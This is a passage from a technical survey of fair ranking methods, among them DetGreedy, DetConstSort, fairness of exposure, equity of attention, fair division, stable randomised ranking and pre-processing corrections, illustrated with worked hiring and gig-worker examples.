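DetGreedy takes the best score available, which can leave two groups needing the same place. Suppose four groups have targets of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and the two strongest candidates come from the two small groups. DetGreedy gives them the first two places. The first three places must include at least one member of each large group, since 0.4 × 3 is 1.2, but only one place is left.

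With two or three groups this can't happen. Suppose the list meets all the rules through place k, and groups 1 and 2 both need place k + 1. Each must be behind its exact target by some fraction, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and adding one more place's worth of target must push each up to a whole number or beyond:

$$r_1 + p_1 \ge 1 \quad \text{and} \quad r_2 + p_2 \ge 1$$

All k places are filled, so if two groups are behind, the other groups must be ahead by the same total. If there are only two groups, they therefore can't both be behind. With three groups, group 3 must be ahead by $r_1 + r_2$, but its maximum keeps that lead below 1. Adding the two inequalities then gives $p_1 + p_2 > 1$, which is impossible because the targets of all the groups sum to 1. This argument fails with four groups, because the other two can each be almost one candidate ahead.

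DetCons avoids the dead end in this example by accounting for later places in the list. When no group is about to fall short, it picks from the group with the lowest $\lceil p_a k \rceil / p_a$, which is the group whose minimum will rise soonest. At the first place, this value is 2.5 for the 40% groups and 10 for the 10% groups, so DetCons starts with the large groups, but the two best candidates in the pool then come no higher than fifth. A variant, DetRelaxed, rounds these values up and uses scores to break the resulting ties.

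DetConstSort gives each candidate a deadline, the latest place the candidate can occupy. It moves down the list until some group's minimum rises, then puts that group's next candidate in the next empty place and records the deadline. It then moves the candidate up past lower-scoring ones for as long as each of them can drop a place without missing their deadline. In the example, the best candidate keeps first place and the second-best comes sixth. Geyik and colleagues prove that DetConstSort always meets the minimums, for any number of groups, because the minimums at place k never add up to more than k.

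They have no such proof for DetCons and DetRelaxed, but neither failed in simulations with a million ranking tasks for each number of groups from two to ten. DetGreedy failed more often as the number of groups grew, though it had the highest nDCG. LinkedIn chose DetGreedy to re-rank its recruiter search results by gender, and the share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%.

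### When groups overlap

In LinkedIn's rule each candidate belongs to exactly one group, but a real candidate has a sex, a race and an age at the same time. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, set out the general problem. Let $W_{ij}$ be the value of putting candidate i in place j, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the candidate gets that place and 0 if not. For each attribute ℓ, such as being a woman or being over 50, $P_\ell$ is the set of candidates who have it. The task is to maximise

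$$\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\, x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{k\ell} \le \sum_{j \le k} \sum_{i \in P_\ell} x_{ij} \le U_{k\ell}$$

for every prefix k and attribute ℓ, where L and U are the minimum and maximum counts. The operator can choose these freely, so FA\*IR's table and LinkedIn's bounds are both special cases.

The problem is manageable if nobody has more than one of the attributes. With maximums only, filling each place with the best remaining candidate who breaks no limit produces an optimal list for the usual measures of utility. When there are also minimums, the team finds the best list by converting the problem into one of sending goods through a network at the lowest cost.

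Filling each place with the highest-scoring candidate the limits allow can fail when candidates belong to more than one group. Suppose a list has two places, at most one of which may go to a woman and at most one to a Black candidate. The pool contains a Black woman with a score of 10, a White woman with 9 and a Black man with 8. The Black woman takes first place, which uses up both limits, so neither of the others can take second. The White woman and the Black man would make a valid list, but choosing them means passing over the highest-scoring candidate.

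This case is easy to solve at a glance, but the general problem is much harder. Celis and colleagues prove that once candidates can have three of the attributes each, deciding whether any valid list exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Their proof starts from a well-known problem, which is to pick as many sets as possible from a collection without any two sharing a member. They turn each set into a candidate and each member into an attribute, and allow at most one candidate with each attribute. Filling the list then solves the original problem.

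An operator has two main ways around this. One is to treat every combination of attributes as a separate group, as Geyik and colleagues suggest, but each combination then needs its own target, and three attributes with two values each already produce eight. The other is to keep the original limits and use the algorithm of Celis and colleagues, which can solve the problem exactly when there are few combinations. Its running time grows roughly as the number of places to the power of the number of combinations. With eight combinations, ten places take on the order of a hundred million steps, and a hundred places take far too many to be practical.

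The other way is to accept an approximate answer. If the limits are only maximums and the pool has plenty of suitable candidates for each place, a fast algorithm produces a list with at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the best possible value, where Δ is the largest number of attributes any candidate has. The list may exceed the limits by up to a factor of two. When Δ is three, the algorithm guarantees only a fifth of the best value, and a group limited to five members could have ten. Celis and colleagues expect much better results in practice, because the bad cases require valuable candidates with unusually many attributes. They designed the method for documents and web pages, and warn that using it to rank people would give individuals different chances depending on their attributes.

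### A rule for age without age bands

To apply any of these methods to age, an operator has to divide it into bands. People aged 29 and 31 may then fall into different groups, while people aged 31 and 39 count as the same. Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Bubble Sort*, avoid bands by looking at pairs. In a fair list, by their definition, the older of two people is as often above the younger as below. If $N_{\text{below}}$ counts the pairs in which the older person is lower and $N_{\text{above}}$ the pairs in which the older person is higher, the fairness of a list of n people is

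$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{below}} - N_{\text{above}}|}{n(n-1)/2}$$

A list that runs strictly from youngest to oldest, or the reverse, scores 0, and a perfectly balanced one scores 1. The operator sets a minimum score, and the algorithm looks for the list that meets it while reversing the fewest pairs from the original order.

Suppose four applicants, in order of score, are aged 25, 30, 40 and 35. The older person is lower in five of the six pairs and higher in one, so the imbalance is 4 and φ is 0.33. Fair Bubble Sort swaps two neighbours who add to the imbalance, here a younger person directly above an older one. Each swap changes the order of only that pair, so it cuts the imbalance by 2. Swapping the first two applicants gives 30, 25, 40, 35. Swapping the second and third then gives 30, 40, 25, 35, with the older person higher in three pairs and lower in three.

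A suitable swap always exists while the list is unbalanced in this direction. If no younger person stood directly above an older one, the list would run from oldest to youngest and would not have this imbalance. Reversing any pair, neighbours or not, changes the imbalance by at most 2, so getting from an imbalance of 4 to 0 takes at least two reversals. Fair Bubble Sort never undoes a swap, so it uses exactly the minimum number of reversals.

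However, many lists can be optimal in this sense. If the algorithm first swaps the second and third applicants and then the third and fourth, the ages run 25, 40, 35, 30. This list is also perfectly balanced after two swaps, but the 25-year-old keeps first place. Neither the fairness measure nor the distance depends on where in the list a swap happens, although first place gets far more attention than fourth. A list can also be balanced when middle-aged people fill both the top and the bottom. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses such patterns and doesn't guarantee any group a share of the top k.

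In a second version, the penalty for reversing a pair grows with the gap between the two scores, and the algorithm always makes the swap with the smallest penalty. The result is not always optimal, but in about 700,000 small cases that the team solved exactly, the total penalty was at most 1.46 times the minimum. They conjecture that this ratio stays below 2 when scores are evenly spaced. On four real datasets, this version reached the same values of φ as FA\*IR and DetConstSort with less disruption to the original order. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the other two methods were designed to meet group shares and required age or income to be divided into bands.

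### When a quota raises true quality

All these methods measure utility by the original scores, so a constraint cannot raise it. But if the scores undervalue one group, the constrained list could contain better candidates than the original. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, worked out when this happens for the Rooney Rule. The National Football League adopted this rule in 2002, requiring teams to interview at least one minority candidate for each head coaching job.

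In their model, a committee picks k finalists from n applicants in a majority group and αn in a minority group. Everyone has a true potential drawn from the same power-law distribution, in which the probability of a potential of t or more is

$$P(Z \ge t) = t^{-(1+\delta)}$$

In such distributions, a few people are far above the rest, as with scientists' citation counts. The committee estimates the majority applicants' potential correctly but divides the minority applicants' potential by a bias factor β greater than 1. It then picks the k applicants with the highest estimates.

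The rule has no effect if a minority applicant makes the shortlist anyway. If none does, the committee has to replace its lowest-ranked finalist with the highest-rated minority applicant. This improves the shortlist only if that applicant is actually stronger than the finalist, despite the committee's lower rating.

The calculation is simplest when there are two finalists and the bias is so extreme that the committee puts every majority applicant ahead of every minority one. If the best of the majority has an expected potential of z, the second-best has δ/(1+δ) times z, and the best minority applicant has $\alpha^{1/(1+\delta)}$ times z. The rule therefore raises expected quality if

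$$\alpha > \left(\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^{1+\delta}$$

With δ = 1, the second-best majority applicant is half as valuable as the best, and the rule is beneficial when there is more than one minority applicant for every four majority applicants. When δ is close to 0, the best applicant in even a very small group can be expected to be better than the second-best in a large group.

With a finite bias, the rule helps only above a certain value of β. For two finalists, δ = 1 and a large pool, Kleinberg and Raghavan's formula gives these thresholds:

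| Minority applicants per 100 in the majority | Bias factor above which the rule raises expected quality |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.85 |
| 50 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 8.9 |
| 25 or fewer | none |

The argument that the rule improves quality is therefore good when the groups are similar in size, but it weakens quickly as the minority gets smaller. With 30 minority applicants per 100 and a bias factor of 10, the expected gain is only about 1% of the replaced finalist's potential. The rule improves the shortlist in just 40% of the cases where it changes anything, and the average rises only because the gains are larger than the losses. If δ is 0.5 instead of 1, the same rule lowers expected quality, because potentials are then so far apart that the bias seldom changes who ranks higher.

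If the rule raises expected quality for a given number of finalists, it also does so for a larger number. It also raises expected quality under almost any form of bias against the minority when there are two finalists, the groups are equal in size, the pool is large enough, and potential has an upper limit, as it does when the committee works with percentiles.

These results depend on the "we are all equal" assumption that both groups have the same distribution of potential. If minority applicants are weaker on average, the thresholds rise, and an employer can't tell from its own hiring record whether they are. Kleinberg and Raghavan show how to estimate β from past hires, but their estimate also assumes equal potential. It finds no bias exactly when the employer has hired minority applicants at the rate random selection would produce.

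A ranking needs more than one reserved place. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) extends the rule to a minimum of ℓ candidates, and also models a panel that revises its bias after seeing how the people it chose perform. In *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020) study whole lists and prove that a family of simple constraints can counteract the bias optimally in a more general version of the model. Under what they call natural assumptions about how quality is distributed, minimums like the Rooney Rule's recover almost all the utility lost to the bias.

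A small example suggests why. Suppose three minority candidates have true scores of 10, 8 and 6, three majority candidates have 9, 7 and 5, and the system divides the minority's scores by 2.5. The minority candidates then appear to have 4, 3.2 and 2.4, so all three fall to the bottom, and the top two have true scores that add up to 16. DetGreedy with a target of half puts the majority candidate with 9 first and the minority candidate with 10 second, for a total of 19, the highest possible. Dividing all of a group's scores by the same number keeps the order within the group, so the ranking lacks only the correct way to interleave the two groups. The minimums give a good estimate of that if the groups are equally strong and the pool is large.

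In the same example, the constraint can lower the top two's total if the errors differ from person to person. If the system also gave the candidate with a true score of 6 the highest observed score in the minority group, DetGreedy would put that candidate second. The top two would then total 15, one less than with no constraint.

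## Dividing exposure between groups and individuals

A list can satisfy a rule on group shares and still divide attention unevenly between the groups. In the example of the four equally suitable gig workers, a platform's biased model scored them slightly apart: A (0.92) and B (0.91) in the blue group, C (0.90) and D (0.89) in the red. The order A, C, B, D has one worker from each group in the top two, and it passes LinkedIn's strict rule for a target of half at every place. But if the first place gets 0.5 of the attention and each later place gets half as much as the one above it, the blue workers get 0.625 in total and the red workers get half that, 0.3125.

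Exposure-based methods constrain how much attention workers receive. No single order of these four workers can give the two groups equal exposure, so the platform has to show different orders to different searchers.

### Choosing probabilities instead of an order

Singh and Joachims worked out how to choose the best mixture of orders. Their method starts with a table P, in which $P_{ij}$ is the probability that candidate i takes place j. Every candidate must stand somewhere, so each row adds up to 1, and every place must hold someone, so each column does too. With u for the scores and v for the weights of the places, the task is to maximise

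$$u^T P v = \sum_i \sum_j u_i\, P_{ij}\, v_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad f^T P g = h$$

The second equation is the fairness constraint. The vector f usually holds each candidate's group and score, g is usually the same as v, and h is a number, often zero.

Ten candidates can be ranked in 3.6 million orders, but their table has only 100 entries. Expected utility and exposure are both weighted sums of those entries, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

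The platform then turns the probabilities into lists. Birkhoff and von Neumann proved that every such table is a weighted mixture of actual orders. To find such a mixture, a program picks an order that uses only entries above zero, gives it a weight equal to the smallest entry it uses, subtracts that weight from each entry used, and repeats with what is left. It never needs more than (N − 1)² + 1 orders for N candidates, or ten for the four workers. For each search, the platform draws one of these orders at random, with probability equal to its weight. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) extends the procedure to lists that show only the top k.

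### Three definitions of a fair share

Singh and Joachims tried three constraints. The simplest gives both groups the same average exposure. The platform could do this by showing A, B, C, D in half of all searches and C, D, A, B in the other half. Each group then gets 0.46875, and utility falls from 0.8556 to 0.8500, or about 0.7%. The linear program finds a cheaper solution, which mixes the groups within each list:

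| What the platform shows | Blue exposure | Red exposure | Utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D every time | 0.750 | 0.188 | 0.8556 | – |
| A, C, D, B every time | 0.563 | 0.375 | 0.8531 | 0.3% |
| A, B, C, D and C, D, A, B, half each | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.8500 | 0.7% |
| A, C, D, B and C, A, B, D, half each | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.8513 | 0.5% |

These are losses in measured utility. The example assumes that the four workers are equally suitable, so employers would actually lose nothing.

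In Singh and Joachims's example, three men rank just above three women, with each person scoring 0.01 below the one before, and giving the two groups equal exposure lowers utility by 0.4%. This constraint does not depend on the scores, so if the women scored 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 instead, it would produce the same lists and lower utility by about a fifth.

The second constraint makes each group's average exposure proportional to its average score:

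$$\frac{\text{Exposure}(G_0)}{U(G_0)} = \frac{\text{Exposure}(G_1)}{U(G_1)}$$

Here $U(G)$ is the group's average score. Sorting the six applicants by score gives the men 1.75 times as much exposure per point of relevance as the women, and the constraint brings this ratio down to 1. For the four workers, the constraint gives the blue group an exposure of 0.474 and the red group 0.464, which are close because the groups' average scores are close. The platform would show A, C, D, B in about 53% of searches and C, A, B, D in the rest.

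No mixture can satisfy this constraint if the blue workers' average score is more than four times the red workers', because the blue workers would get only four times as much exposure even if they always came first. Singh and Joachims suggest adding candidates from neither group, who can take up some of the surplus exposure.

The third constraint makes clicks proportional to merit. Singh and Joachims assume that the chance of a click is exposure times relevance, so a group with higher scores already gets more clicks from the same exposure. For the four workers, this constraint leads back to showing the two mixed lists almost exactly half the time each. If every candidate counts as a separate group, relevance cancels out completely:

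$$\frac{\text{Exposure}(i) \times u_i}{u_i} = \text{Exposure}(i)$$

Everyone must then have equal exposure, however different their scores.

Zehlike and colleagues connect this framework to both opposing views of scores, since equal exposure fits "we are all equal" and exposure proportional to merit fits "what you see is what you get".

A ranking that satisfies a group constraint can still treat individuals very differently. In the equal-exposure solution with the highest utility, A and C each get 0.375, while B and D each get 0.094, a quarter as much, although B scores higher than C. The program keeps utility high by giving most of each group's exposure to its strongest member. Showing whole groups in turn lowers utility slightly more but gives B and D 0.156 each. Singh and Joachims note that their framework allows groups of one, so an operator can require exposure in proportion to merit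 for every individual. For the four workers, this would reduce utility by about 0.8%.

### Keeping accounts over many lists

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, reached individual fairness by another route. Their platform keeps a running account of the attention each candidate has received and the attention they deserved, and uses each new list to reduce the imbalance. They call the goal equity of amortised attention. If $a_i^l$ is candidate i's share of the attention in list l and $r_i^l$ their share of the relevance, then over m lists any two candidates should have

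$$\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{m} a_i^l}{\sum_{l=1}^{m} r_i^l} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{m} a_j^l}{\sum_{l=1}^{m} r_j^l}$$

Unfairness is the sum of everyone's imbalances, whether positive or negative:

$$\sum_i |A_i - R_i|$$

where $A_i$ and $R_i$ are the totals so far. For each search, the algorithm looks for the order that makes this sum as small as possible, while keeping the list's nDCG above a chosen fraction θ of the original. This is an integer program, because each candidate must take exactly one place in the list.

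Suppose the platform sets no quality floor and shows A, B, C, D first. The best second list is the exact reverse:

| Worker | Deserved per list | Received in list 1 | Balance | Received in list 2 | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.254 | 0.533 | +0.279 | 0.067 | +0.092 |
| B | 0.251 | 0.267 | +0.015 | 0.133 | −0.103 |
| C | 0.249 | 0.133 | −0.115 | 0.267 | −0.097 |
| D | 0.246 | 0.067 | −0.179 | 0.533 | +0.108 |

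Total unfairness falls from 0.589 to 0.400. Repeating the first list would have doubled it to 1.178. In the third list, B and C move to the top.

A minimum quality requirement for every list can permanently keep someone out of first place. Any list with D at the top has less than 99% of the original utility, so if the platform required 99% in every list, D could never come first, however much attention the platform owed D. Biega and colleagues mention setting a minimum for average quality instead, which would allow an occasional weaker list.

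The researchers tested the algorithm on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as relevance. They repeated one search 20,000 times for each city. When the platform always sorted by rating, unfairness grew by the same amount with every search. The algorithm stopped this growth when it had no quality floor to meet. In the version where only first place gets attention, unfairness came close to zero each time every listing had been at the top once. This takes 3,944 searches in Boston, so some hosts could wait a long time for their turn.

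Results were better when the team rotated among seven kinds of rating, such as cleanliness and location. Different listings did well on different ratings, and many had tied scores, so the algorithm could reorder them without lowering ranking quality. It performed worst on artificial data in which relevance fell exponentially down the list and only first place got attention. There, even a quality floor of 50% allowed only the original order.

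Solving the problem for thousands of candidates in every search would take too long, so the algorithm considers only 100 of them, some chosen because they are the most relevant and others because the platform owes them the most attention. In some runs, none of those owed the most attention could go to the top without pushing ranking quality below the floor, and unfairness began to grow again.

The total also doesn't show how the unfairness is spread among candidates. It is the same whether one candidate is short by 0.2 or twenty are short by 0.01 each. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) describes a similar weakness in its own measure, which can give similar values to a ranker that is fair to individuals and one that isn't.

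### Attention from the wrong searchers

Measures of total exposure count attention from every searcher equally, so a platform could give a job seeker their fair share by showing their profile to employers who have no use for it. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, give the example of a site that shows men for high-paying jobs and women for low-paying ones. Such a site can divide exposure perfectly and still be plainly unfair. They propose dividing impact instead, which they usually measure as exposure to each searcher times relevance to that searcher.

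Their main example has two searchers and two items, recast here as employers and job candidates. Employer 1 rates Ann 0.8 and Ben 0.3, employer 2 rates Ann 0.5 and Ben 0.4, and each sees only the top candidate. Ann's ratings add up to 1.3 and Ben's to 0.7, so exposure in proportion to merit gives Ann an average of 1.3 of the two top places and Ben 0.7. The most useful way to do this is to show Ann to employer 1 every time and to employer 2 in 30% of searches.

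| Method | Ann's impact | Ben's impact | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by score | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Exposure in proportion to merit | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Random order | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Fair division | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

Ben can object to exposure in proportion to merit because it gives him 0.28, while a random order would give him 0.35 and Ann's places would give him 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.42. Economists who study fair division say that Ben envies Ann's allocation because he would do better with her places. Saito and Joachims require that nobody envies anyone else and that nobody does worse than under a random order.

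The problem can be much worse in large markets. They construct a market with n searchers and n items in which allocating exposure in proportion to merit gives the weakest item at most 4n/(n + 1)² of the impact it would get from a random order. With 100 searchers and 100 items, that is under 4%.

They maximise the product of everyone's impacts, which economists call Nash social welfare. The product is zero if anyone gets nothing, and adding 0.1 to a small impact raises it more than adding 0.1 to a large one. In the example, showing Ann to employer 1 and Ben to employer 2 gives the largest product, 0.32, and neither Ann nor Ben would want to trade. If searchers see only the top place, the method always meets both requirements exactly. For longer lists, it meets them approximately if each item has enough others that are almost as relevant to every searcher.

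The program needs a probability for every combination of searcher, item and place. *Fast solution to the fair ranking problem using the Sinkhorn algorithm* (2024) speeds up the calculation by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table until they have the right totals.

Saito and Joachims ran simulations with 100 searchers, 50 items and five visible places. When popularity was most concentrated, sorting by score left 80% of the items at least 10% worse off than a random order would. Exposure in proportion to merit left 40% that much worse off, and fair division left none. But searchers lost more utility under fair division as popularity became more concentrated.

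A setting α lets an operator recover some of the utility by giving more weight to high-merit items. In the simulations, α = 1 cut envy by more than 40% compared with exposure in proportion to merit and lowered utility by at most about 4%. But with α = 2, Ben's impact falls to 0.24, which is worse than under either a random order or exposure in proportion to merit.

Fair division benefits candidates more when searchers want different people. If all searchers have the same preferences, as in the four-worker example, every worker wants the positions with the most exposure, and only equal exposure prevents envy. A worker with a score of 0.01 would then get as much attention as one with 0.92. An operator who finds this unacceptable can raise α, but then has to decide how much merit should count.

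### Fair on average, lopsided in a single list

The constraints in Singh and Joachims's program hold on average over many randomly drawn lists, but a single list can be far from that average. When the two groups take turns at the top, every employer sees a list with one group entirely above the other. If a coin flip decides which group goes first, the blue group's average exposure after 100 searches is still typically about 6% away from its target.

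The same table of probabilities can also produce different lists. A mixture of A, C, D, B and C, A, B, D has the same table as a mixture of A, C, B, D and C, A, D, B. Whichever group is favoured in a list gets 1.5 times the other's exposure in the first mixture and twice as much in the second. The linear program treats the two mixtures as identical.

Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair*, argue that this matters most in areas such as recruitment, where the law may require every list to be fair. They note that when random lists have the right group shares only on average, the number from each group in the top k typically varies by about √k. In a top ten, that is about three people, so a list that should have five women could easily have two or eight.

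The algorithm draws only from lists that meet the group rule. It also gives each candidate a minimum probability of appearing on each page of results, so someone with a slightly lower score isn't always ranked below a close rival. For two equally represented groups and logarithmic weights, it guarantees at least 81% of the best possible utility. In experiments, it met both requirements every time and lost at most 6% of utility compared with existing methods. The groups must be separate or nested, so it can't handle sex and race together when they overlap.

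*Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022) also draws only from lists that meet minimums and maximums for each group in the top k. Its method works even if the platform has only the order of the candidates and not their scores.

### Proportional to which score?

A rule that makes exposure proportional to merit requires scores with meaningful ratios, because shifting every score by the same amount can change each group's fair share. Subtracting 0.88 from each of the four workers' scores leaves 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The order and the gaps stay the same, but the blue group's fair share of exposure rises from 51% to 70%. Many ranking models learn only to put candidates in the right order, so their training gives no reason to prefer one set of scores over the other.

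Saito and Joachims make a related objection that applies even if the scores are sound. They ask why exposure should be proportional to merit rather than, for example, to merit squared, and they find no principled justification for any particular choice.

One reply is to use scores with a natural zero. Singh and Joachims define relevance as a probability, so a score of 0.77 means that 77% of employers making the search would find the applicant relevant. Twice the score then means twice as many interested employers. This answers the objection about the zero point but not the one about squares. Biega and colleagues rescale ratings linearly for their experiments, but say that a platform that knows better how relevance relates to worthiness could use another formula. They also offer equal attention as an option when the operator suspects that the scores are biased and can't correct the bias.

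*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* offers a different reply that avoids ratios. It starts from the probability that each candidate is among the best k, given the system's uncertainty about their merit. A linear program then maximises utility while ensuring that each candidate's chance of appearing in the top k is at least φ times that probability. The probabilities depend only on how candidates' merits are ordered, so rescaling merit without changing the order doesn't affect them. The method needs a good estimate of the system's uncertainty, which many rankers don't provide.

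### Is a random order arbitrary?

Randomised lists may seem unstable to the people in them. A job seeker can be first in one search and last in the next, although nothing about them has changed. *Stability and Multigroup Fairness in Ranking with Uncertain Predictions* (Devic, Korolova and colleagues, 2024) shows that sorting by score can also be unstable. If the platform retrains its model and the scores of B and C change by 0.01 each, B and C may swap places and stay swapped in every later search.

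The team defines a ranking method as stable if small changes in the predictions cause only small changes in each candidate's chance of getting each place. If r(P) is the table of chances that the method produces from predictions P, it is γ-stable when

$$\max_{i,k} |r(P)_{ik} - r(P')_{ik}| \le \gamma \sum_{i,\ell} |P_{i\ell} - P'_{i\ell}|$$

for any two sets of predictions P and P′. Here ℓ runs over the labels a candidate might have, such as "irrelevant", "suitable" and "extremely relevant".

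A fixed ranking can meet this stability standard only by ignoring the predictions and always giving the same order, which makes it useless. In a fixed ranking, an item's chance of holding a given position is either 0 or 1, so any change in the order makes some chances jump from one to the other. Stability rules out such a jump when the predictions change only slightly. Since any set of predictions can be turned into any other through a series of slight changes, the order can never change.

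A method called uncertainty-aware ranking does meet it, with γ = 1. It draws a label for each candidate from the predicted probabilities, sorts by these labels and breaks ties at random. If the only labels are "suitable" and "unsuitable", the chance that candidate i stands above candidate j is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_i - p_j}{2}$$

where p is the probability of being suitable. With scores of 0.91 and 0.90, B stands above C in 50.5% of searches. If the scores change places, this falls to 49.5%, whereas under sorting it falls from 100% to 0%. Devic and colleagues point out that the American National Basketball Association already uses something similar for its draft, a weighted lottery in which teams that need new players more have better odds.

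They also treat stability as a fairness requirement. If a model gives similar people similar predictions, a stable ranking gives them similar chances of each place, while sorting can put the same person ahead every time. They also prove that if a model's predictions are right on average for each group, the group's chances of each place are approximately right too. However, the bound on the error grows with the length of the list and can become too loose to be useful. With three labels, 30 candidates and an average prediction error of 0.01, it allows an error of 0.9 in a probability.

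Their experiments, on American census data and records of student dropouts, compared how pairs of neural networks ranked 30 people when trained on the same task with different random noise. Under uncertainty-aware ranking, the largest change in anyone's chance of holding a given position averaged about 0.01. Under sorting, it averaged 0.95 on the census data and 0.68 on the student data, which means that at least one person changed places in about 95% and 68% of comparisons. This is a strict test for sorting, because a swap between neighbours at the bottom counts as much as a fall from first place to last.

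This stability substantially reduces utility. Uncertainty-aware ranking kept about 73% of the best possible utility on the census data and 86% on the student data, compared with about 55% for a random order. An operator can mix it with sorting to lose less utility, but the ranking becomes less stable.

Devic and colleagues assume that people care only about their chances of getting each place in the ranking. This is reasonable for a job seeker who appears in hundreds of searches. But an applicant to a college that ranks candidates once a year gets only one random draw, and may not be satisfied with fair odds. Singh and Joachims suggest basing the draw on the searcher's identity, so that someone who repeats a search gets the same list. This makes the site less confusing to use, but doesn't help an applicant who gets only one draw.

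*Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) presents a method that, instead of using a lottery, can return several possible rankings when the data don't clearly favour one. The result counts as stable if, for most data points, the rankings returned with and without that point have at least one in common. For a top-k list, the method may return more than k candidates. A college could use it to see which applicants are too close to separate, but would still need a way to choose among them.

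### Making up for a bad place

Exposure rules let a group make up in lower positions for what it loses near the top, but prefix rules do not, because they judge each cutoff separately. Suppose four blue and four red candidates appear in the order blue, red, red, red, red, blue, blue, blue, and attention again halves at each step. The blue group gets 0.53 of the attention and the red group 0.47, which is close to equal. But the top five contain only one blue candidate, so the list fails LinkedIn's rule for a target of half.

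The better rule depends on how people use the list. If a recruiter invites the first five candidates and ignores the rest, the three blue candidates at the bottom get nothing, even though the exposure calculation credits them with some attention. If thousands of customers browse the list and some read further than others, total exposure is closer to the attention candidates receive, though attention helps a worker only if it leads to a job.

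A prefix rule also needs no estimate of how attention declines. With the logarithmic weights from the admissions example, the same list gives the blue group 2.01 and the red group 1.95, which is still nearly equal. But the order A, C, D, B gives the blue workers 50% more exposure than the red workers if attention halves at each position, and only 27% more with logarithmic weights. An operator using the wrong attention model could therefore calculate that a list meets an exposure target when it doesn't.

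Prefix rules are also easier for an outsider to check than rules about exposure over many searches. An auditor needs only one list and the candidates' groups to see whether the list breaks a prefix rule. An auditor checking exposure needs the probabilities used to generate the lists or a long record of what the platform showed.

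## Training rankers to be fair, and the limits of a fair score

The re-ranking programs in the last two sections take the scores as given, and most of them need every candidate's group label each time they produce a list. Pre-processing instead corrects the data used to train the scoring model, and in-processing corrects the training itself. A model trained in either way can often rank new candidates without their group labels.

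### Correcting the training data

Rus, Yates and de Rijke compared three pre-processing methods for recruitment in *A Study of Pre-processing Fairness Intervention Methods for Ranking People* (2024). They wanted to avoid using group labels at ranking time because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation bars companies from processing sensitive information about applicants, with exceptions for gender and age. A developer could correct lawfully collected training data once, and recruiters would then not need real applicants' group labels.

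The first method, CIF-Rank, estimates what a candidate's data would look like if the candidate belonged to another group. It uses a causal model, a diagram of which facts influence which others, to estimate how much sex or nationality has changed each feature and score, then adds or subtracts that amount. Suppose it attributed the whole three-point gap between the average man and the average woman in the admissions example to sex. Every woman would gain three points, so f would rise from 8 to 11 and overtake e, who has 10. Applicants can easily understand such a change, but CIF-Rank needs their group labels to adjust new data.

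LFR replaces each candidate's features X with a blend X′ of a few typical profiles, called prototypes. If $M_k^A$ and $M_k^B$ are the average weights of prototype k in the blends of groups A and B, training minimises

$$A_z \sum_k |M_k^A - M_k^B| + A_x (X - X')^2 + A_y L_y$$

The first term makes both groups use each prototype to the same extent, so that the blends reveal little about group membership. The second keeps each blend close to the original features. The third, $L_y$, penalises blends that no longer separate suitable from unsuitable candidates. The constants set how much weight each term gets.

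iFair also uses prototypes, but tries to keep candidates as far apart as they were on their non-sensitive features. Two applicants with similar qualifications should therefore get similar new profiles. This doesn't help much if the remaining features also reflect sex, because men will then still resemble other men more than they resemble equally qualified women.

Rus and colleagues trained a standard ranking model on data corrected by each method and compared the results with FA\*IR, which re-ranks the finished list using group labels. One dataset, BIOS, contains online biographies from 28 occupations. A language tool with known gender stereotypes scored each biography by how closely it matched the job title. The other dataset contains XING profiles for 44 occupations.

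| Method | XING: disadvantaged gender in top ten | XING: nDCG | BIOS: disadvantaged gender in top ten | BIOS: nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30% | 0.57 | 20% | 0.86 |
| CIF-Rank | 32% | 0.79 | 22% | 0.93 |
| LFR | 32% | 0.70 | 26% | 0.77 |
| iFair | 30% | 0.97 | 27% | 0.52 |
| FA\*IR, target of half | 38% | 0.98 | 33% | 0.98 |

Pre-processing raised the disadvantaged gender's share by at most seven percentage points on average, and it made the balance worse in some occupations. LFR improved the balance in 20 of the 28 BIOS occupations but worsened it in seven. On XING, LFR increased the share of the already over-represented gender in 17 of 44 occupations, and iFair did so in 20. Rus and colleagues trace some of CIF-Rank's failures to occupations where the training and test data were biased in opposite directions. Their measure of individual fairness barely changed with any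 method.

The XING results are weak evidence. Each occupation has 40 profiles, of which 40% were held back for testing, so the "top ten" contained ten of only 16 people. The large swings in nDCG also make it hard to say how much pre-processing worsens the ranking for the searcher.

Another approach is to re-rank the training lists with FA\*IR and train an ordinary model on the result. *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking* (Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo, 2018) tested this on a search for technical experts in which women were 10.5% of the candidates. With that percentage as the target, the model ranked women exactly as low as it did without FA\*IR. With a target ten percentage points higher, it learned to favour women based on their gender, and its lists became much less accurate.

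### DELTR: a penalty on the exposure gap

In-processing also works without correcting the data, but the developer must choose a definition of fairness that training can optimise. Rus and colleagues note that European law sets no exact minimum to aim for, whereas American practice has an "80% rule".

Zehlike and colleagues chose equal average exposure. Their method, DELTR, extends ListNet, a "listwise" method whose loss compares whole lists. ListNet turns the scores into each candidate's chance of coming first:

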